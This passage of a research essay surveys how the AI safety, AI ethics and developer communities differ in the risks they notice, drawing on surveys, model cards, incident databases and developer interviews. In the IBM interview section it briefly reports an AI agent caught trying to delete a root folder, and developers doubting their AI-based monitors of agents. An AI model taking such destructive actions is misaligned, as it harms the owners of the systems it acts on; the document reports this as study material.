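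The difference in wording probably accounts for most of the apparent contradiction, and career choice helps explain the makeup of the alignment workforce. Asking the same people both questions would test this directly. Until someone does, the makeup of the safety community is poor evidence about who fears AI.

### The ethics community

The ethics community's best-known meeting is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) wrote to 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. Three quarters of respondents claimed expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some claiming both. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% were liberal and none were conservative or libertarian. About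 42% of respondents said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group.

These percentages are rough because the response rate was 6.5%, but the conference's papers suggest a similar mix of disciplines. Laufer and colleagues classified 61% of the papers as scientific or technical and 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts. The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is therefore not simply one between engineers and humanists.

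Conservatives are nearly absent from both communities, so left-right politics is also unlikely to explain why AI safety researchers worry about takeover and AI ethics researchers about discrimination. Their absence could give both communities the same blind spot. Gender would be the most obvious comparison, but the available studies of FAccT cover expertise, politics and geography and do not settle whether men make up a smaller share of its authors than of alignment researchers.

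### The dispute over where the safety agenda comes from

Several critics argue that the safety community's worries reflect its members' place in society. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, as well as Ahmed and colleagues, argue that ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism made the field ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Rationalism here means an online movement devoted to better reasoning, with LessWrong as its main forum.

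According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gebru and Torres also argue that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm that AI systems already do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument, in which devoting limited money, talent and attention to unlikely future disasters takes them away from marginalised people whom AI is harming now. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raise the question of power in the title of their 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, which scholars often cite as a call to bring social science into AI safety.

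The sociological version of the argument is roughly that members of a young, well-educated, mostly male and mostly white group seldom lose a job or a benefit because of a biased algorithm, so such harms seem remote to them. On this account, they also hold a philosophy that gives great weight to future generations, so they think distant catastrophes matter more, and few newcomers question either assumption because the group recruits through the same forums and universities.

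The surveys support the claim that the community is narrow. In free-text answers, alignment researchers themselves described their field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers. The role of longtermist philosophy is less clear. In 2022, only 46% of effective altruists agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed, yet AI risk was one of the movement's two highest-rated causes. Members who agreed with longtermism rated AI risk higher, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about it for the sake of people already alive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism.

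The main reply to the critics is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. People with houses by the sea have a personal reason to worry about rising water, but tide gauges measure whether it is rising. Similarly, a community of young men from elite universities could be right about AI for reasons unrelated to their gender or education. A critic has to find a fault in the argument or the evidence to show that they are wrong.

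That reply is correct, but origins still matter. Nobody can measure the behaviour of AI systems that have not been built, so people rely partly on the judgement of those who have thought about it most. But similar people tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. The critics' case is therefore a good reason to give less weight to the safety community's consensus, but not to its arguments.

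Some people outside the safety community share its concerns, and their agreement deserves more weight than agreement within it. Language researchers with no obvious connection to effective altruism often thought a catastrophe plausible, and the specialists in the Delphi study rated dangerous AI capabilities among the most severe risks. Safety researchers' ideas had already spread widely by then, so neither group was fully independent, but both differed in makeup from the safety community.

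The critics' argument about resources is stronger. Even if the risk of losing control is real, funders could give research on it too large a share of their money. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at a conference meant for both communities, "the safety groups have money and presence". Whether that share is too large depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can reduce the risk, and neither can be determined from the makeup of the community.

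Unusual views can also help people notice risks. Nearly half of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 were vegetarian or vegan, and 27% of those surveyed in 2022 agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. Most people would find the second belief strange, but it gives those who hold it a reason to ask whether AI systems could suffer, a question the Delphi study's severity scale did not cover.

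### What the ethics community may discount

The critics' argument applies to the ethics community too. Scholars have begun to study the safety community's culture, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that little equivalent research exists on the ethics community.

Loss of control is the risk that ethics researchers seem most likely to discount. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures and found that words for catastrophic risk were distinctive of safety papers, while words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were distinctive of ethics papers. Some ethics researchers have considered the danger and rejected it, rather than overlooked it. One 2022 paper, for example, argued that people who fear loss of control assume AI works better than deployed systems often do. This argument weakens as the systems improve.

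The history of AI ethics may explain the disagreement better than the field's demographics do. The field grew quickly after deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Researchers who trained by studying such cases may reasonably want documented evidence before they take a risk seriously. That standard works well for a biased hiring tool, but it would delay recognition of harms that have not yet happened.

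Harm outside the West is a clearer case of neglect. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of the papers, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63% they were all from the United States. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, had a higher share of Western-only papers than the main conference on human-computer interaction, where the share was 76%.

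Such samples can hide a harm completely. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of phone privacy. Designers may assume that a screen lock protects a phone's owner, but in parts of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh women often cannot refuse to let relatives use their phones. A private mode or an easy way to delete things might serve them better. A researcher who studied only American users would probably not think of this.

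The makeup of research teams could plausibly affect which people they study, but the evidence for this is weak. Septiandri and colleagues found no significant link in FAccT papers between the number of countries the authors worked in and how educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the countries of the people studied were. The much larger set of papers on human-computer interaction showed a modest link, with more international teams relying less on people from such countries. The FAccT sample may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

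Convenience also affected whom researchers studied. About 70% of the FAccT papers used only existing datasets, most often American records on income and reoffending, or German records on credit. When researchers collected their own data, they more often studied local people. An Indian researcher who uses a standard American dataset still studies Americans, so hiring from more countries would help most if the new researchers also had the time and money to collect new data.

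Politics may also produce gaps. Laufer and colleagues studied the words used in FAccT papers and concluded that the research centres on care and fairness, which psychologists have found liberals emphasise. They list freedom, self-determination and spirituality among the values that were not research topics there. A conference with more conservative or libertarian members might have produced more research on state power or the treatment of religious believers, though nobody has tested this. Laufer and colleagues were all on the left themselves and say they began the study partly because they thought the conference lacked political diversity.

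The ethics community seems to overlook some of the same issues as engineers. About 69% of the papers concerned fairness, and most of those dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, which researchers can express as a formula. Few papers concerned regulation or its enforcement. Several respondents criticised this narrow technical focus and the emphasis on machine learning. If the cause is the large share of members with technical training, the ethics community has a milder form of the problem that Cech calls depoliticisation.

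Yet technical members did not always feel welcome. One respondent described people at the conference speaking "with true disdain towards engineers". If that attitude was common, engineers there lacked the equal standing that Longino thought necessary for criticism.

### How far the two communities work together

Each community could correct the other's blind spots, but they have little contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society, and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and research laboratories. They then used a language model to rate how much each paper engaged with the other field and whether it combined the two fields' concerns.

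| Share of papers that | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Confront the other field's position | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Place both fields' concerns side by side | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Engage with the other field and combine their concerns | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Of the papers, 95.4% counted as disengaged. The label sounds harsher than the finding warrants, because it covers any paper that neither discusses the other field in depth nor combines the two sets of concerns. A paper on bias in face recognition, for example, has no particular need to discuss AI takeover. The language model's judgements were also debatable. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they initially had limited agreement with the model. Agreement became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

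Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of co-authorships stayed within one community. Chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected 17% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random.

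They also conclude that contact depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the communities. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so this concentration mostly reflects how co-authorship works in any field where a few people publish a great deal. The boundary is also less sharp than the 83% suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

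The separation does not seem to come from disagreement about how bad the risks are. Bo and colleagues asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate the seriousness of four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions by AI, and human extinction. Once the risks were listed for them, technical researchers, social scientists and governance specialists largely agreed on how serious each one was, and rated biased decisions and extinction highest. Many of the respondents had attended a conference designed to bring the two communities together, so they were probably more open to each other's worries than most of their colleagues.

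Discipline made more difference to how people would study a risk. Technical researchers collaborated least with other fields. Compared with social scientists, they also saw less advantage in using research with human participants rather than benchmarks and other technical methods. Some of the reasons interviewees gave were practical. One put the computing cost of a typical paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Other reasons were about status, and a woman in a highly theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman".

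Her case shows how a group's makeup can affect what it notices even when everyone in it agrees that a harm matters. She could have studied how AI affects people but chose not to, because she was one of few women and her colleagues associated that kind of research with women. Some harms are found only through such research. For example, engineers who developed ways for AI systems to explain their decisions assumed that explanations would help people use the systems well. Other researchers tested this on users and found that explanations could make people trust the AI too much and make worse decisions.

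## The risks developers write down compared with the harms recorded

Developers who write documents about their own models have to think of the risks themselves, unlike respondents to most of the surveys. The most common kind of document is the model card, which accompanies an AI model and describes its uses, limits and risks.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks in model cards with the risks researchers write about and with harms that have already happened. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. A keyword search found a section on risks in 64,116 (14%) of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024.

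Most of these sections were effectively empty, with about 53,000 still containing only the template's instructions. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks. Many of those were copies of other cards, and just 2,672 had text of their own.

Rao and colleagues used a language model to turn the text into short phrases, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". They then merged phrases that meant the same thing, leaving a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. The language model also sorted the risks into seven categories, and its classifications matched human ones on 84% of a sample of 50.

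The data on researchers' views came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then listed 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The data on actual harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. The table shows how much of each source fell into five of the categories.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
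|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two remaining categories were by far the largest for developers. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, compared with 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37%, compared with 24%.

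The 44% figure contradicts the claim that developers ignore bias. The cards also contradict the claim that developers are preoccupied with extreme risks, since less than 1% of the risks in them involved an AI system pursuing its own goals.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) seems to disagree with Rao and colleagues about bias. It examined ten model cards, along with earlier studies and ethical guidelines, and concluded that developers stress what a model can do and how reliable it is, but overlook fairness. Both results could be right if cards devote very little space to risk, and most of that space to bias. Ten cards are also too few to outweigh the thousands that Rao and colleagues studied.

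### Whether the gaps are blind spots

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence about researchers is thin, since the share of the risks they describe that involve malicious use is only five percentage points below the share of incidents that do. The gap for developers is much larger, but inattention is only one possible cause.

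The comparison is difficult partly because the figures are shares of a total. An author who gives nine warnings about bias and one about fraud has noticed fraud, yet fraud makes up only a tenth of the warnings. It would be more useful to know how many authors mention fraud at all, among those whose models would help a fraudster.

Many models are not built for the tasks that appear most often in incident records. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, finds that the most common purpose of the AI systems in recorded incidents is to generate deepfake videos. Someone who shares a program for sorting customer reviews has no reason to warn about fake videos of celebrities.

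Timing also affects the comparison. The tracker attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. More than three quarters of the malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The cards date from July 2024 or earlier, before much of this fraud had happened. The share of developers' warnings that concerned malicious use had already grown fourfold since 2022, which suggests that developers were catching up.

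Hugging Face's template includes the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", and developers wrote most about bias and limitations. Some may have been following the heading rather than thinking about what could go wrong.

Copied model cards also complicate the comparison. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including repeats, because the other two sources can also include the same risk or harm several times. A warning therefore counts again whenever somebody adapts a model and copies its card. Rao and colleagues report the same 44% for discrimination and toxicity in the catalogue of distinct risks, so copying may not have changed the result much. But it is unclear whether they calculated the two figures separately.

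Researchers' lists of risks are a better comparison here than incident records, because they show what other people had noticed. Developers and researchers differ most on socioeconomic and environmental harm. Researchers evidently knew about these harms, but they were listing everything AI might do, whereas a model card describes one model. A person who adapts a small translation model may worry about unemployment and still think its card is the wrong place to discuss it. The gap would then come from the difference in task, which is closer to an effect of developers' role than of their makeup.

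The catalogue provides no way to link any of these gaps to the developers' makeup, because it doesn't include the authors' gender, nationality or training. Some of the developers are probably also researchers.

### What incident databases leave out

The recorded incidents are not a neutral standard either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

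Small differences at each filter add up. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 26% of the first kind would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the second. The harms most likely to get through are sudden and dramatic, with an identifiable victim who speaks English and has the means to complain.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that these databases define an incident as a single event, so a gradual decline in critical thinking, for instance, is unlikely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence on AI. None of the incidents it reviewed included a child's own account. The MIT tracker has never counted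 more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year.

We can't tell from the incident counts in the table whether researchers or developers judge socioeconomic and environmental harm more accurately. Going by those counts, researchers appear to worry far too much about it and developers only slightly too little. But if the databases miss most of this harm, the researchers may be right and the developers may be neglecting a large problem.

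What the databases contain also depends on who runs and uses them. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language media. Atherton (2026), an editor at the database, writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted him to search the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents of political influence that the database added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

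Atherton's search also shows that one curious person can find harms that others had missed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) raises the possibility that the gender, politics or nationality of the people who submit and review incidents biases the record. If so, researchers who use incidents to find risks that developers overlook may miss the harms that submitters and reviewers overlook.

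### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. This was a large natural experiment in open-ended questioning, though many of the researchers who wrote the statements were academics who did not build products.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a random sample of 300 statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, jobs or productivity in 6%, and effects on the media, especially misinformation, in 6%. Technical qualities were at least as prominent, with efficiency in 30% and robustness or reliability in 21%. The researchers did not identify loss of control over AI as a theme.

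These percentages overstate how often authors named a danger. A paper whose method saved electricity counted under the environment, and some authors used "bias" in a purely statistical sense. Others discussed only benefits, or wrote that their work had no negative effects. Even so, the ranking resembles the one in the model cards four years later, with bias the most common social concern and wider economic effects much less common.

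*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers by field and affiliation. About 10% of authors in effect declined to write a statement, for example by putting "not applicable". The table shows how this varied.

| Group of papers | Share without a real statement |
|---|---|
| Theory | 25% |
| Optimisation | 24% |
| Applications | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% |
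| Authors all from universities | 11% |
| Authors from both universities and companies | 9% |
| Authors all from companies | 7% |

Whether a paper included a statement depended far more on its field than on its authors' employer. Theory papers were less likely to include one, though three quarters did. The organisers had said that very theoretical papers could omit the discussion, and a proof about how fast an algorithm converges has fewer foreseeable effects than a medical tool. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that theorists are less alert to social harm.

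Comparing two applied fields is more informative. Statements on natural language processing averaged 223 words, excluding one exceptionally long example, while those on computer vision averaged 166. Computer vision includes face recognition and image manipulation, so a lack of possible harms can't explain its shorter statements. Perhaps language researchers had got used to discussing ethics, which would be a form of socialisation. However, length is only a rough guide to how much thought researchers gave to harms, and there were only 35 language papers.

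The similarity between companies and universities is surprising because the surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists found that their risk judgments varied with their employer. Ashurst and colleagues also found that the main themes were fairly consistent across affiliations. But only 122 papers came entirely from companies, and counting common words can't show whether company authors avoided dangers specific to their employer's products.

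The exceptionally long statement was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and ran to 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on such questions. A small survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues found that the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their statements. OpenAI's example suggests that making it someone's job to look for harms can matter a great deal, though the company may also have chosen people who already cared about the subject.

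NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Other conferences, including ICML and the main computer vision and language conferences, introduced requirements similar to NeurIPS's original one.

### What companies report about newer models

Later research on companies' own reports lets readers follow the same developers over time. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (detailed evaluation) on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact.

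The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from at least 2 for models released in the middle of 2022 to about 0.2 for those from the third quarter of 2025. The score for reporting on bias fell from about 1.4 in the second quarter of 2022 to about 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1 in the following quarter. Some of the decline reflects a changing mix of developers, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

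Changed priorities are a more plausible explanation than lack of awareness or changes in the workforce's makeup. One developer told the researchers that bias was something "we downplay". A company that has already measured a problem almost certainly knows about it, and the AI workforce's gender balance has barely moved for years.

Scores also vary widely between companies. Meta averaged 2.75 for environmental costs, while Anthropic and Mistral averaged zero. There are no published data comparing the makeup of their staff, but differences in gender or training are probably too small to explain that gap.

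The risks developers write down also depend on the type of document. Since 2023, several leading companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Reading only the frameworks might therefore suggest that developers care mainly about catastrophic risks, even though the Hugging Face cards give little sign that they think about them.

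Filings with the American financial regulator show how strongly a requirement can shape what companies write down. Listed companies must warn investors about risks that could matter to them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings the companies involved made before and after each one, then checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk.

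The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. The difference also appears within single companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms.

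Lawyers and executives usually draft securities filings, but the filings, like engineers' model cards, cover technical failures well and cover diffuse social harms badly. So the pattern can arise without an engineering mindset. The law is enough to explain it, because companies have to report harm to the public only if it could also affect investors.

The risks that companies disclose can change quickly. Before 2024, company filings omitted the relevant risk in 85% of incidents involving harmful portrayals of social groups. Since then, the figure has been 3%. Companies began to disclose many types of AI risk after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and European rules on online platforms and AI came into effect soon afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate the effects of these events, but any of them explains the drop better than a sudden change in who works at the companies.

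### When authors know about a risk and leave it out

Research on AI-generated music shows how a paper's omission of a risk can mislead readers. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of papers. At a specialist music conference in 2024, 29 papers discussed possible harms in an optional ethics statement, and 13 of those (45%) mentioned copyright infringement. Among 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of them with authors from companies, 13 had an ethics statement, but only two of those statements mentioned copyright infringement.

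The prominent papers seldom mentioned copyright, but six of their 13 statements addressed whether the researchers had obtained their data legally, so the researchers must have considered the issue. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging possible infringement. The researchers were willing to name other harms, and seven of the statements discussed the effect on musicians' work and income.

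Requiring an ethics statement does not necessarily help. Barnett and colleagues also looked at a conference on musical instruments that required one. Of 50 relevant papers, 49 included a statement, but many covered only what the instructions asked about, such as funding and consent.

If a document lists a risk, somebody noticed that risk, unless the author copied the text. An omission is much weaker evidence that nobody noticed the risk. Recorded harms can show that an omitted risk was real, but not why the author left it out.

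Model cards probably mention overreliance on AI more often than the risk counts show. It accounted for almost none of the risks in the cards, but Rao and colleagues also found that many cards advise people not to rely on the model for legal or medical decisions. Those are warnings about overreliance, and the classification probably placed at least some of them in another category. Without those warnings, overreliance would be the best candidate for a true blind spot, because researchers wrote about it often and many individual developers have little to lose by mentioning it.

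The NeurIPS statements are better for testing the effect of team makeup, because the authors' names and affiliations are public. Researchers could ask the authors about their backgrounds, then compare what mixed and uniform teams wrote about similar work.

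## What developers say in interviews about the risks they consider

Interviewers can ask developers why they left a risk out, which documents rarely show. The most detailed recent interviews concern AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as databases and web services. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of an agent they were building.

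### Risks in AI agents at IBM

Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles, from a list of eight, that most concerned them for their product, then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. In the interview, they described recent team discussions about each principle and ranked five risks that the researchers had picked at random from those the developer had rated relevant. Finally, they drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The diagram puts the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and shows the team's controls against each.

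| Principle | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing | 24 |
| Transparency and explainability | 20 |
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Privacy protection and security | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Human-centred values | 2 |

Only two of the 35 chose fairness, although bias was prominent in model cards, whose template includes a question about it. The risks developers mention evidently depend a good deal on what they are asked about.

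When describing their own products, 19 developers raised model inaccuracy, because an agent's errors build up as it takes more steps. Sixteen worried that nobody could explain or trace what an agent had done. Leaks of confidential or personal information came up in 14 interviews, and attacks on or damage to connected systems came up in 10. One company's security team had caught an agent "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wiped the computer.

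Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks close to the product ahead of wider harms such as job loss and the loss of users' privacy. They contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI.

The ranking exercise is weak evidence of how developers prioritized job loss, because that risk came under the wellbeing principle. Only the three developers who had chosen wellbeing could have had it among their five risks, and only one did. That developer seems to have ranked it fourth, just above the agent's effect on the environment. The other 32 developers' choice of principles is better evidence that job loss was a low priority.

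The results on privacy are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Sixteen developers included at least one risk of leaking confidential information among their five. Thirteen of them ranked such a risk first, assuming the published lists run from most to least important, as the quotations imply. But this category covers both personal data and trade secrets. One developer ranked it first because clients always worried about sharing personal details with outside tools. Developers noticed leaks that could lose them a client, but they said less about how much personal data agents need to act on people's behalf.

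### Why known risks got a low priority

Developers mostly explained their rankings by whether the product would succeed. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how serious a failure would be after release, and 11 whether it would comply with the law. Some developers gave priority to problems that nobody yet knew how to fix, and ranked a risk lower when the remedy seemed straightforward.

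The most common obstacle to acting on risks was engineering cost, which 22 of the 35 developers cited. Twelve said that safeguards could make an agent perform worse. For example, an agent with fewer tools can do less damage, but customers may find it less useful. Ten said that safety work competed with business priorities, and nine that they were short of time.

Fifteen developers described having limited responsibility for risks, either because another team had built the component or because they thought the risk was outside their job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and added that regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority.

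Most of these are reasons for neglecting a known risk, so they are not evidence of blind spots. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that developers who did not emphasise job loss or privacy may still have been aware of these risks. Blind spots are more plausible where developers had no guidance. Nine developers said the technology was too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, so they had to rely on their own judgement.

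Acting on a risk did not necessarily solve it. Fifteen developers restricted their agents to predetermined actions or responses, and 14 added checks on the agents' work, often by another AI model. But 17 worried that their controls were unreliable, partly because many used the same kind of technology as the agents. One developer had resorted to a disclaimer, which they called "a crappy solution".

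### Disagreement about privacy in Europe

If developers' shared background gave them the same priorities, they should rank risks similarly. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers from 12 European countries in summer 2024 and asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. The risks were poor management of training data, models that memorise and leak data, unintended uses of what people type into a system, attacks that extract information from a model, and harmful uses such as deepfakes.

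The 25 developers ranked the five risks in 23 different orders. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so 25 random rankings would also be expected to produce about 23 different orders. The risks' average positions ranged only from 2.7 to 3.3, and random rankings would put each at about 3. Harmful uses, data management and memorisation each came first on seven lists, but each also came last on at least four.

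Of the 25 developers, 21 were men and 24 had a master's degree or a doctorate. Klymenko and colleagues found little agreement in how the developers ranked the risks, even among those with the same level of education, similar experience or employers of similar size. A similar makeup therefore doesn't guarantee similar priorities. But these developers could still share a blind spot, which ranking a list of risks would not reveal. The researchers asked an open question before showing the list, but they had sent everyone the interview guide in advance, which may have influenced the answers.

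Some of the disagreement came from differences in the developers' work. One said that attacks were likely on a system open to the public but hardly mattered in the controlled settings they knew. Others ranked a risk high because of a recent incident or, like some of the IBM developers, ranked it low because solutions existed. These reasons suggest that a developer's job affects which risks seem urgent, but the researchers did not check whether people in similar jobs ranked risks similarly.

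### How developers used to learn of harms

In earlier interviews, developers often said they had learned of social harms from the people affected. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Teams often discovered serious unfairness only when customers complained or journalists wrote about it. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online."

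In the survey, about half of those asked said their team had found possible fairness problems in its products. Of the rest, 80% suspected there were problems they had not yet found. Practitioners could suspect blind spots without knowing where to look for them. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few used quizzes about fairness when hiring.

One case gives some support to the idea that a team's makeup matters. Customers had complained that an image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others. A developer on the team said they could easily check pictures of Beyoncé but would not recognise a Taiwanese celebrity whom the system had missed. A Taiwanese colleague might have noticed the fault before release and could have helped fix it. But Holstein and colleagues point out that no team can have all the cultural knowledge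 that a product sold worldwide requires, so they also recommend sharing knowledge between teams and bringing in outsiders for particular tasks.

University researchers, who don't have customers to report problems, also reacted late. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them in AI or related fields. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, and 18 had experience with such consequences. But none regularly tried to anticipate them. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none.

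The main obstacles to considering risks were the lack of a formal process and the pressure to publish quickly. Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board, which in the United States reviews risks to a study's participants but not to society at large. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely. One researcher changed her topic after commenters on Reddit raised something she had not considered.

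Seven of the 20 interviewees were women, and they did not proactively anticipate consequences either. That is slight evidence against gender as the main explanation, but because all seven were in the same profession, we can't tell from their answers what people outside it would have done. Several interviewees also said they had few collaborators with different backgrounds, so they may have missed helpful criticism.

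### Who is responsible and who can object

Developers may notice a harm but leave it unaddressed if they all think someone else should deal with it. *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) reports on interviews with 21 people in Australia, split equally between universities, government and companies. About three quarters were men and 85% were white. All of them considered ethics an important part of their work, but they spread responsibility for it widely. They said that laws, employers and clients set the limits, and that users and the AI systems themselves helped determine what happened after release.

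The interviewees accepted some responsibility, because their clients and managers seldom understood the technology. One described the division of labour as someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Another said that data scientists are told to maximise profit or clicks without any moral guidance, so they can end up placing a company's advertisements on a neo-Nazi website that nobody at the company wanted to support.

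Both explanations are compatible with this division of labour. If a manager asks for more clicks, the developer's role determines the goal. But developers make many technical choices to reach it, and one interviewee admitted to making these trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences and expectations", without understanding what they meant for other people. A developer's background could matter most in decisions like these, which no manager checks.

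Developers who object to the goal itself have less influence. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found that job insecurity and organisational incentives limited what software engineers could do about their ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. The researchers surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, and let them name their own concerns instead of choosing from a list. Some worked at non-profit organisations and firms outside the technology industry, so the problem is not confined to large technology companies.

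IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a newer survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, and most said they would ignore the problem when work put them in a compromising position. The developers did not necessarily work on AI, but those who regretted a project had noticed its effects, at least afterwards.

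A person who notices a harm may also need numbers to convince colleagues. Some of Holstein's interviewees wanted fairness metrics for this purpose, because colleagues could easily dismiss a single complaint as an isolated case. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argues that tools such as model cards add to the authority of quantified evidence and push lived experience aside. If so, a company could hire people who know a harm first-hand and still ignore them until someone measured the harm.

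### How well the role effect explains the pattern

The strongest alternative explanation is that developers' roles, rather than the group's makeup, shape which risks they consider. IBM's developers gave reasons tied to the success of their products, and the computer scientists blamed the pressure to publish. Vaughan's research on *Challenger* likewise showed that production pressure can lead conscientious people to accept a danger.

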